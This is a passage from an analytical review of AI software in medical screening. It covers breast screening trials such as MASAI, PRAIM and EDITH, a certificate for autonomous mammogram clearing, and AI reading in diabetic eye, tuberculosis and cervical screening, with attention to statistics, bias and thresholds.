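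Countries organise double reading differently. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. Two radiologists there discuss any case that either reader flags. Recall rates vary too. Without AI, radiologists recalled 2.0% of women in the Swedish trial MASAI and 3.8% in the German study PRAIM, compared with 4.2% in the English programme.

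A machine can save readings by replacing one of the two readers, by clearing examinations autonomously, or by sorting examinations so that one radiologist reads most of them and two read only the riskiest. In Sweden, MASAI tested sorting and ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing a reader. The British trial EDITH will test both. In all three studies, at least one radiologist or other trained expert reads every mammogram.

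### MASAI: one reader for most women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes scores of 1 to 9 as low or intermediate risk.

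About 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The danger was that a lone radiologist would miss cancers that a second one would have caught. To find out, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the interval cancers that appeared over the next two years:

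| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of a 20% rise in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target. By a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the limit past the margin.

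The widely reported 12% reduction in interval cancers comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the trial did not show that AI causes such a reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but overstates the evidence for the method. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

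The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, with 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 larger tumours against 48, and 43 tumours of typically more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even the last difference, the largest in relative terms, could be due to chance. The three counts are also not independent, because one tumour can appear in all of them.

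The increase in sensitivity is better established, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. If AI-supported reading had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but left the same 1.76 interval cancers as standard reading, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. The AI group had roughly one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found at screening.

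The other six could be earlier detection or overdiagnosis. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that 22 of the 41 extra cancers in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women were in situ, which raised the possibility of overdiagnosis. The final detection figures were more reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round will provide better evidence, because if AI found cancers early that would have been found anyway, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

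MASAI is good evidence that a Swedish programme can use this software to drop the second reader for nine women in ten without a large rise in interval cancers. It can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It provides no evidence for screening without a radiologist. Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University.

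### ScreenTrustCAD: a machine as the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading. If the AI scored an examination above a fixed threshold, it went to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the researchers could see which cancers each combination of readers would have picked up.

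One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, about 4% more than the 250 found by two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. Recalls were 4% lower. Recalls can fall even when the AI raises many false alarms, because radiologists can dismiss them at the consensus discussion. Two radiologists plus the AI found more cancers than two radiologists alone, but using all three readers adds work.

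The difference of 11 cancers is small. ScreenTrustCAD also tested only radiologists who knew that a colleague was reading the same images. A radiologist paired only with a machine may become more careful or may rely on the machine more.

Some services have moved to routine use of AI anyway. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* mentions clinics in Hungary and the United States and the programme in Denmark's Capital Region. After the Danish programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, recalls fell by about a fifth and the reading workload fell by a third. These improvements are large, but they come from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at about the same time, such as in equipment or staff, could have contributed.

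### PRAIM: what happened when radiologists chose

PRAIM was much larger than either Swedish study and closer to ordinary use, but it was not randomised. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites read the mammograms of the 461,818 women analysed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Stefan Bunk is the company's co-founder and chief technology officer. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

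The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists first read the highly suspicious examinations without an alert. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

In the AI group, the safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably an overstatement because each woman's second radiologist might have flagged some of them. The researchers don't yet know how many of the women whose alerts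 were rejected also had cancer.

Radiologists could choose between the AI viewer and their usual software for each examination. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. In more than half of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI.

Radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklist before opening an examination, so their choice of viewer was far from random. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for comparing suspicious images. The control group therefore received more than its share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues call this a "severe selection bias" and had to change their planned analysis because of it.

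#### How the adjustment works

The researchers estimated each examination's propensity score, which is the probability that radiologists would read it with AI, based on which radiologists were reading and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. They weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 minus its score and each one in the control group by its score. This method, overlap weighting, gives the most influence to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

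Suppose that one pair of radiologists reads 100 examinations with a normal tag, 90 of them with AI, and 100 without the tag, 30 of them with AI. Three-quarters of the AI group then has the tag, compared with one-eighth of the control group. The weights remove the difference:

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Not tagged normal | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |

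After weighting, 30% of each group has the normal tag, so the tag can't explain any remaining difference in the number of cancers found. In PRAIM, the adjustment changed the results considerably:

| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
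| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment widened the gap in detection, as one would expect if the control group had started with more cancers. It also turned a higher recall rate in the AI group into a slightly lower one, probably mainly because radiologists who recall more women also used the AI viewer more often. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

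Overlap weighting can balance only the factors that the researchers put into the model. The examinations without a normal tag ranged from slightly unusual to almost certainly cancer, and the main model treated them all alike. If radiologists chose their viewer partly by how suspicious an examination looked, some bias would remain. The published counts contain a hint of this. Among examinations without a normal tag, the software rated 3.7% in the AI group as highly suspicious, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, although differences between sites, which the model adjusts for, could also explain the gap.

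Eisemann and colleagues tested their result in several ways. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the model made no difference, and adjusting for individual radiologists instead of pairs changed the increase from 17.6% to 19.0%. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. It found an increase of 0.8%, which they took to mean that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias large enough to explain about half of the 17.6% increase is still possible.

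The increase was also mainly in early cancers, with in situ cancers accounting for 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers was 7.8% higher, but the confidence interval ran from −4.3% to 21.3%, so PRAIM did not show that AI finds more of them. The researchers have not yet reported interval cancers, which would help to show how many of the extra cancers detected mattered.

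PRAIM makes it likely that the software helped German radiologists find more cancers, and its results agree with the higher detection rates in Sweden. The size of the effect is much less certain than one would expect from the number of women in the study, because a larger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove bias in how radiologists chose their cases.

### EDITH: a British trial of both arrangements

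The UK government announced the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) in February 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) said that the technology already allowed one specialist to do the work of two "safely and efficiently", but this is one of the things the trial is meant to test. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* expected the trial to start in April 2025, but the health service began inviting women in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Cambridge is the first of 30 planned sites, and nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years. There are no results yet.

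The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and describes three groups:

- Two experts read the mammograms without AI.
- One expert reads them, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
- AI reads them first. One expert then reads those it rates low-risk and two read those it rates high-risk, with the AI's rating available to them. Cases with a very high score always go to arbitration, in which a further expert or a panel makes the final decision.

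The researchers will randomly assign an arrangement to each clinic each day. Women can opt out, in which case two experts read their mammograms without AI. If the software can't read a woman's images, for instance because she has breast implants, two experts read them, but the researchers still count her in her original group. The results will therefore show how each arrangement works for everyone who comes to be screened, including women whose images the software can't read.

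Each centre will use one AI system, also chosen at random. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, told LBC that her team had tested four systems for accuracy (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). Because each centre uses only one system, differences between centres could make the systems appear to perform differently. To account for this, the researchers plan to run the competing systems on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial.

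The trial's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers are looking for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept an increase of no more than two recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the first analysis will come before the researchers can count them all.

EDITH should eventually measure the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. If 1.9 per 1,000 women have interval cancers over three years, as in earlier English data, each group of about 220,000 women would have about 420 cases. The study could then detect a change of roughly 15 to 20%, while MASAI, with 82 and 93 cases in its two groups, could have missed a change of 30%. EDITH's result won't apply to autonomous clearing, because at least one expert will read every woman's mammogram.

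### Vara's certificate for clearing without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received European certification for what it calls autonomous triage. If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report the result without a radiologist reading the images. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining examinations. The company describes this as the first such certificate for breast AI anywhere. The certificate covers organised screening programmes, but not women who have symptoms.

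An earlier certificate allowed the software to act as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*. The new certificate allows it to close a case alone.

The company credits the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to Vara, ATMON sets each site's thresholds and monitors for changes in X-ray equipment, technical faults and shifts in daily results, including cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside fixed limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every examination. Vara also presents ATMON as a way to meet the human oversight duties in EU law.

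This kind of monitoring is necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted enough from those in earlier tests that the software needed new thresholds. A monitoring system should detect such a shift quickly. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, so if a new X-ray machine raised the share of normal tags from 57% to 65%, the change would be noticeable within a week or two.

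It is much harder to notice that the software has started to miss cancers. The same site would find about 12 cancers a month. If missed cancers lowered that number by a fifth, it would take about eight months to distinguish the fall clearly from chance, and a fall of a tenth would take more than two and a half years. Pooling data from many sites would help if the problem affected all of them, but not if it came from one site's equipment. The most direct check would be to have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but even a sample of 10,000 might contain only one or two cancers that a radiologist would find. Neither Vara's press release nor its longer post mentions such a check.

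Vara says its product is available to programmes across Europe, subject to national guidelines, but it has not named any programme that uses the product to clear women. Vara wrote in a post that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". In Germany, where Vara says more than half of the national programme uses its software, a binding guideline governs screening and two radiologists read every examination. The guideline would probably have to change before the German programme could use the product to clear women.

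The certificate has received little independent assessment. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara hasn't named the notified body, the organisation that assessed the product for certification. The article's more serious objection is that PRAIM, which Vara calls an important part of the evidence, tested AI-supported double reading rather than the autonomous clearing that the certificate allows.

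### Whether fully read studies can justify unread cases

A study in which radiologists read every examination can still provide evidence about letting software clear some examinations without them. The immediate loss from clearing is the number of cancers that radiologists would have found in the cleared examinations, not counting those they would also have missed. PRAIM's radiologists read the examinations that the software had tagged as normal, so the study can be used to estimate this loss.

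In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, about 1.2% of all the cancers found in that group. They made about 310,000 readings and recalled 1,905 women. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, they spent about 170 hours reading for each cancer found. There were also roughly 94 false alarms per cancer. The comparable estimate for clinician review of skin lesions that DERM had cleared was 37 to 61 hours per cancer. Radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending this time elsewhere, for example on examinations that the software flags as suspicious.

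Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57%. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The share of cancers missed also compares well with the earlier archive studies, in which machines cleared about half of the women and missed up to 10% of cancers.

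However, PRAIM probably underestimates the number of cancers lost. Radiologists using the AI viewer could see the normal tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. Some may have trusted the tag and looked less carefully. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. These were 2.1% of the control group's cancers, and the rate was almost twice that in the AI group. With so few cancers, the difference could be partly due to chance. Radiologists moving odd-looking cases to their usual viewer could also explain it. But if the control group's rate is closer to the truth, clearing loses nearly twice as many cancers, or one for every 90 or so hours saved.

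The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. Removing the normal ones would raise the prevalence of cancer among the rest from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. Radiologists may read differently when cancer is more common (the prevalence effect), so the estimated 15% fall in recalls is uncertain.

Vara also updated the AI models three times during PRAIM, and each site's threshold determines how many women the software clears. The results apply to the certified product only if its current models and thresholds perform at least as well. Studies of other products can't establish this. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian archive study in which AI sorting could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Under double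 reading, a cut of more than half requires that some women have no human reader, so the study is relevant to autonomous clearing. However, it tested another company's software on stored three-dimensional images.

PRAIM therefore justifies a trial of autonomous clearing, but not routine use. A randomised trial could rule out a large rise in interval cancers, but it could hardly detect the loss that PRAIM suggests, about one cancer in every 10,000 women screened. Even if all of those cancers appeared before the next screen, interval cancers would rise by only about 5%, and a trial would need more than three million women in each group to detect that reliably. A cheaper first step would be to repeat PRAIM with the normal tags hidden, so that radiologists read every examination with their usual care and the software's misses could be counted properly.

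## Eye, tuberculosis and cervical screening: where machines have read alone

Machines first cleared screening tests without a human reader in fields other than breast and skin screening. In 1998 the FDA approved a machine that could clear cervical smears, and in 2018 it approved one that reads photographs of the eye. Since 2021, WHO has accepted software in place of human readers for chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening.

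### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015) explain in *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* that this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Screening therefore has to find it in people who still see well.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, tests whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, or swelling in the central retina. A member of the clinic's staff takes four photographs. One algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the eye, so the operator can retake them while the patient is still there. A second algorithm looks for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines its findings into one result without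 a clinician having to look at the photographs. People with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and American guidelines recommend another test in a year for those with no or mild disease.

The FDA based its decision partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. At least one of them was affiliated with IDx, the system's maker. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated the system after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The 819 people with complete results divided like this:

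| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, compared with the targets of 85% and 82.5% discussed with the FDA. The confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true value could be below the 85% target. Positive predictive value, calculated from the counts in the table, was about 73%, far above DERM's 17% for skin cancer, mainly because about 24% of these people had the disease. The researchers deliberately recruited some people at higher risk. Among the 500 people not recruited for higher risk, prevalence was 19%.

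Almost all of the 25 missed cases were moderate. The system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It did slightly worse when the reference standard also included the retinal scans, flagging 47 of 51.

The system couldn't give a result for 33 people, or 4% of those with a reference grading, because their photographs were too poor. Keeping the figure that low took repeat photographs, since only 65% of participants had usable ones from the first set, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease, so a clinic has to refer people without a result. If it treated them as clear, sensitivity would fall to about 83%.

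Because the question is narrow, the system can clear people who have signs of other eye diseases. Eleven people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system cleared six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma, which an eye specialist might have noticed. The system also cleared 13 of 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration.

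The trial didn't test ophthalmologists alongside the system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, but those studies involved different patients. The stronger argument for the system is that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. A test with 87% sensitivity that everyone takes finds more disease than a perfect test that only half take, provided the flagged patients then go to a specialist.

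#### What happened in clinics

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. That figure doesn't show how many patients take the test or how many of those flagged reach a specialist.

Accuracy in later studies depends on how the disease is defined. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study that found a sensitivity between 79% and 91% and a specificity between 85% and 94%, depending on the grading standard. The FDA has since cleared a rival, EyeArt, and *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%. Those figures come from a separate study, so they can't show that EyeArt is better. Makers have also written much of the newer evidence. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic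 retinopathy*, for example, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a third system in more than 1,200 patients, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retina specialists when Google tried its retinopathy screening software there. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment before an ophthalmologist reviewed the pictures. Researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). Most of the nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy, but Beede and colleagues found that their ability varied, so software that gave consistent assessments could help.

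Many of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, and the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs from the first six months as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. A strict quality check protects patients from a guess based on a blurred picture, but when it rejects a photograph that a nurse could have read, a healthy person may have to travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

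A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%, and 31.5% of patients received referrals, some because of ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study tested the software in real clinics but did not test letting it clear patients without human review.

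Scotland has used software for the first round of grading for more than a decade. The software clears photographs that are good enough to assess and show no sign of retinopathy, and people grade the rest. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, trained graders who aren't doctors make the first assessment in established European programmes, a second grader checks positive and uncertain cases, and ophthalmologists settle disagreements. Even without the software, then, a healthy patient's photographs would seldom have reached a doctor.

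In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, English researchers compared automated grading with the screening service's usual grading. They sent disagreements between the two to arbitration. They did not send photographs that both had cleared, so the comparison is weakened by partial verification.

### Tuberculosis

In tuberculosis (TB) screening, software is used to select people for a sputum test. It gives each chest X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores above a threshold coughs up a sample, which a laboratory or a portable machine tests for the bacterium, and people who test positive can start treatment. Those below the threshold go home, in some programmes without anyone having looked at their X-ray.

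In 2016, WHO considered software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) and found too little evidence to recommend it. In 2021, it decided that programmes may use the software "in place of human readers" for both screening and triage of people aged 15 and over in populations where it recommends TB screening. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

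The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products, which WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes. The developers had no access to the test X-rays, and WHO's panel didn't know which results belonged to which brand. The evaluators compared software and human readers with laboratory tests for the bacterium:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, screening | 90–92% | 23–66% |
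| Human readers, screening | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Software, triage | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Human readers, triage | 89–96% | 36–63% |
| WHO's target | above 90% | above 70% |

The evaluators set the software's thresholds to give a sensitivity close to 90% in every case, so the informative column is specificity, which varied greatly between products and places. In screening, neither the software nor the human readers reached the target.

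WHO's panel concluded from the overlapping ranges that software and people differed little. But the ranges are so wide that a programme could replace a good human reader with much worse software and still fall within them. The results do show that human readers did not set a high standard for software to meet.

#### When nobody else can read the X-ray

The panel also pointed out that many places have few or no radiologists. General practitioners or staff without radiology training often read the X-rays there, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

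Suppose a district wants to screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 have TB, and its only radiologist has time to read 2,000 X-rays. If she reads a random 2,000 and catches 95% of the cases among them, she finds 38. Software that catches 85% but reads all 10,000 X-rays finds 170. The radiologist would do better in a comparison on the same 2,000 X-rays, but without the software nobody would read the other 8,000.

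This argument doesn't justify replacing a radiologist who has time to read everything, though WHO's recommendation doesn't restrict the software to places with a shortage. Nor does it help if the laboratory can't test everyone the software flags. The software also checks only for TB, so it may clear someone whose X-ray shows another lung disease. WHO notes that the ethical consequences of missing it differ between people who came to a clinic for help and people whom a programme approached.

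#### How a programme sets its threshold

The same product at the same threshold can perform very differently in two places. People who visit a clinic with a cough tend to have more advanced TB than people found at home through mobile screening, and scars from earlier TB can look like new disease. A new version of the software can also change the scoring scale. In one South African programme, the best thresholds for three successive versions of a product were 40, 47 and 20.

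WHO therefore tells programmes to calibrate the software locally, following the procedure in *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Staff recruit people similar to those the programme will screen. Everyone has an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the software's score, which avoids partial verification. An online tool then calculates the sensitivity, specificity, number of missed cases and cost of follow-up tests at each threshold, and the programme uses these results to choose a threshold.

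Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) provide realistic numbers in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*. They tested version 7 of one product, CAD4TB, on 501 people with TB and 938 without it, from five community studies in South Africa. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 44.9%. At 10, they were 85% and 54.1%. The developer's own threshold is 50. For 10,000 people with a TB prevalence of 2%, these results imply:

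| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TB cases flagged | 180 | 170 |
| TB cases missed | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | 5,400 | 4,498 |
| Sputum tests | 5,580 | 4,668 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 finds ten more people with TB but requires 912 more sputum tests, or about 91 per extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a test and how many the laboratory can process. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works for WHO, describes the threshold as a decision for the programme rather than a purely technical choice.

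Calibration requires a large study when TB is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs about 138 people with TB (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). Finding that many takes about 920 participants in a clinic where 15% of patients have TB, but about 6,900 in a community where 2% do, and each participant needs a sputum test. Researchers can instead gather known cases from existing records, but those people may be sicker than the ones a community programme would find.

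Many programmes therefore look for a quicker way to choose a threshold. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, lists four strategies, from choosing one threshold and keeping it to running a full calibration study. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe a practical method they developed for a screening project already under way in Manila.

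#### Results in the community and current guidance

The South African results are disappointing for software that WHO had already recommended. Specificity at 90% sensitivity was far below the 70% target. The software was also worse at distinguishing TB in people with HIV, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.85 in people without HIV. For people without symptoms, whom only screening is likely to find, the area was 0.79. The true sensitivity may be lower, because in two of the five studies people gave sputum only if they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so TB that caused neither would not have been counted.

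Even so, Scott and colleagues estimated that giving sputum tests only to the people the software flagged would cost $2,207 to $3,745 for each person found and started on treatment, compared with $4,698 if everyone were tested. Diagnostic yield fell from 65% to between 40% and 59%, but the software still flagged nearly everyone who was probably infectious.

WHO (2025) has kept the recommendation and its age limit. In June 2025 it approved six products after an independent evaluation, as the HIV patients' organisation EATG reported in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*. Anyone the software flags should still have a confirmatory test before treatment. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rechecking the threshold after any substantial software update, and caution that there is still little evidence on whether the software improves survival or cure.

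WHO's guidance doesn't require a programme to let the software clear people alone. A human can read every X-ray alongside it, or check its positive results before anyone has a sputum test. WHO also suggests an arrangement in which a person rereads all the abnormal X-rays and a portion of the normal ones, for example 10%. Rereading some of the normal X-rays can reveal missed cases, but the software still clears the rest alone.

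### Cervical smears

A cervical smear holds thousands of cells, and the few abnormal ones can be anywhere on the slide. Laboratories were short of people to search for them, and tired readers made errors with serious consequences. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes two kinds of machine that engineers built in response: one that screens slides without a cytotechnologist, and one that picks out parts of the slide for a cytotechnologist to examine.

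AutoPap scanned cervical slides and ranked them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. In 1998, the FDA allowed laboratories to archive the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, without human review. Abràmoff and colleagues call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, but AutoPap had been clearing slides for 20 years by then. AutoPap sorted slides instead of naming a disease, but this difference mattered little to women whose slides were archived without review.

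The MAVARIC trial, published in 2011, tested machine-assisted reading on samples from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Laboratories read some samples only manually and others both manually and with machine assistance. Assisted readers examined mainly the small areas the machine had selected. They found about 8% fewer cases of serious pre-cancer or cancer than readers who searched the whole slide, and specificity barely improved. The investigators advised against using assisted reading for primary screening.

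One of the two machines in the trial was a successor to AutoPap that could also mark slides as needing no further review. In routine samples, archiving those slides would have missed fewer than 1% of the serious abnormalities. The machine was more dependable at clearing the most normal slides alone than at guiding a person through the others, probably because it is easier to recognise an obviously normal slide than to judge where on a slide to look.

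Other studies of assistance have been more favourable. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020) reread 1,500 archived smears for *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*. Machine assistance raised the number of smears in the most serious pre-cancerous category by 20%, but it also raised the number in an uncertain category, which often turns out to be harmless, by 83%. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a much larger Chinese study of 700,000 women, reports that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal results. A figure this high means little when most women are healthy, as is also true of negative predictive value, and it measures agreement with cytologists rather than with biopsies.

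Nearly all cervical cancers result from long infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which a laboratory can detect chemically. Since the end of 2019, laboratories in England have tested each sample for the virus first and examined the cells only if they find it. Most samples test negative and are never examined under a microscope, so automating the reading matters less than it did, though better software can still help with the rest.

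### The conditions for reading alone

Five conditions made autonomous clearing easier to accept in these programmes, though none of the three meets all of them fully. Breast and skin assessment compare as follows:

| | Eye | TB | Cervix | Breast | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeatable image | Usually | Partly | Usually | Usually | Partly |
| Confirmatory test | Specialist examination | Sputum test | Examination and biopsy | More imaging and biopsy | Dermatologist and biopsy |
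| Repeated screening | Yearly | Not always | Every few years | Every two or three years | No |
| Slow disease | Usually | No | Usually | Varies | Varies |

A narrow question is easier to test thoroughly. Breast screening is narrow because a mammogram reader looks for one disease in one organ. Skin assessment is broader because the reader must distinguish several cancers and pre-cancers from many kinds of harmless lesions.

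The image should also be nearly the same whoever takes it. Mammography, with its standard views and specialised equipment, comes closer to this than skin photography, where using a different phone can change the label DERM gives.

All five fields have a confirmatory test for people the machine flags. If that test is cheap, the programme can set a low threshold for flagging and miss fewer cases. A TB programme may be able to offer a sputum test to half of the people it screens, but a breast programme couldn't recall half of the women. In skin assessment, the first confirmatory step is usually a dermatologist's opinion, so every false alarm takes up dermatologists' time, which the machine was supposed to save.

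Repeated screening gives another chance to catch a missed case, but the machine may well make the same mistake again if the image hasn't changed. Repetition works for retinopathy because the disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse, usually while doctors can still treat it. The same is true of most cervical pre-cancers, but only partly true of breast cancer, because the fastest-growing tumours tend to appear between screenings, as interval cancers.

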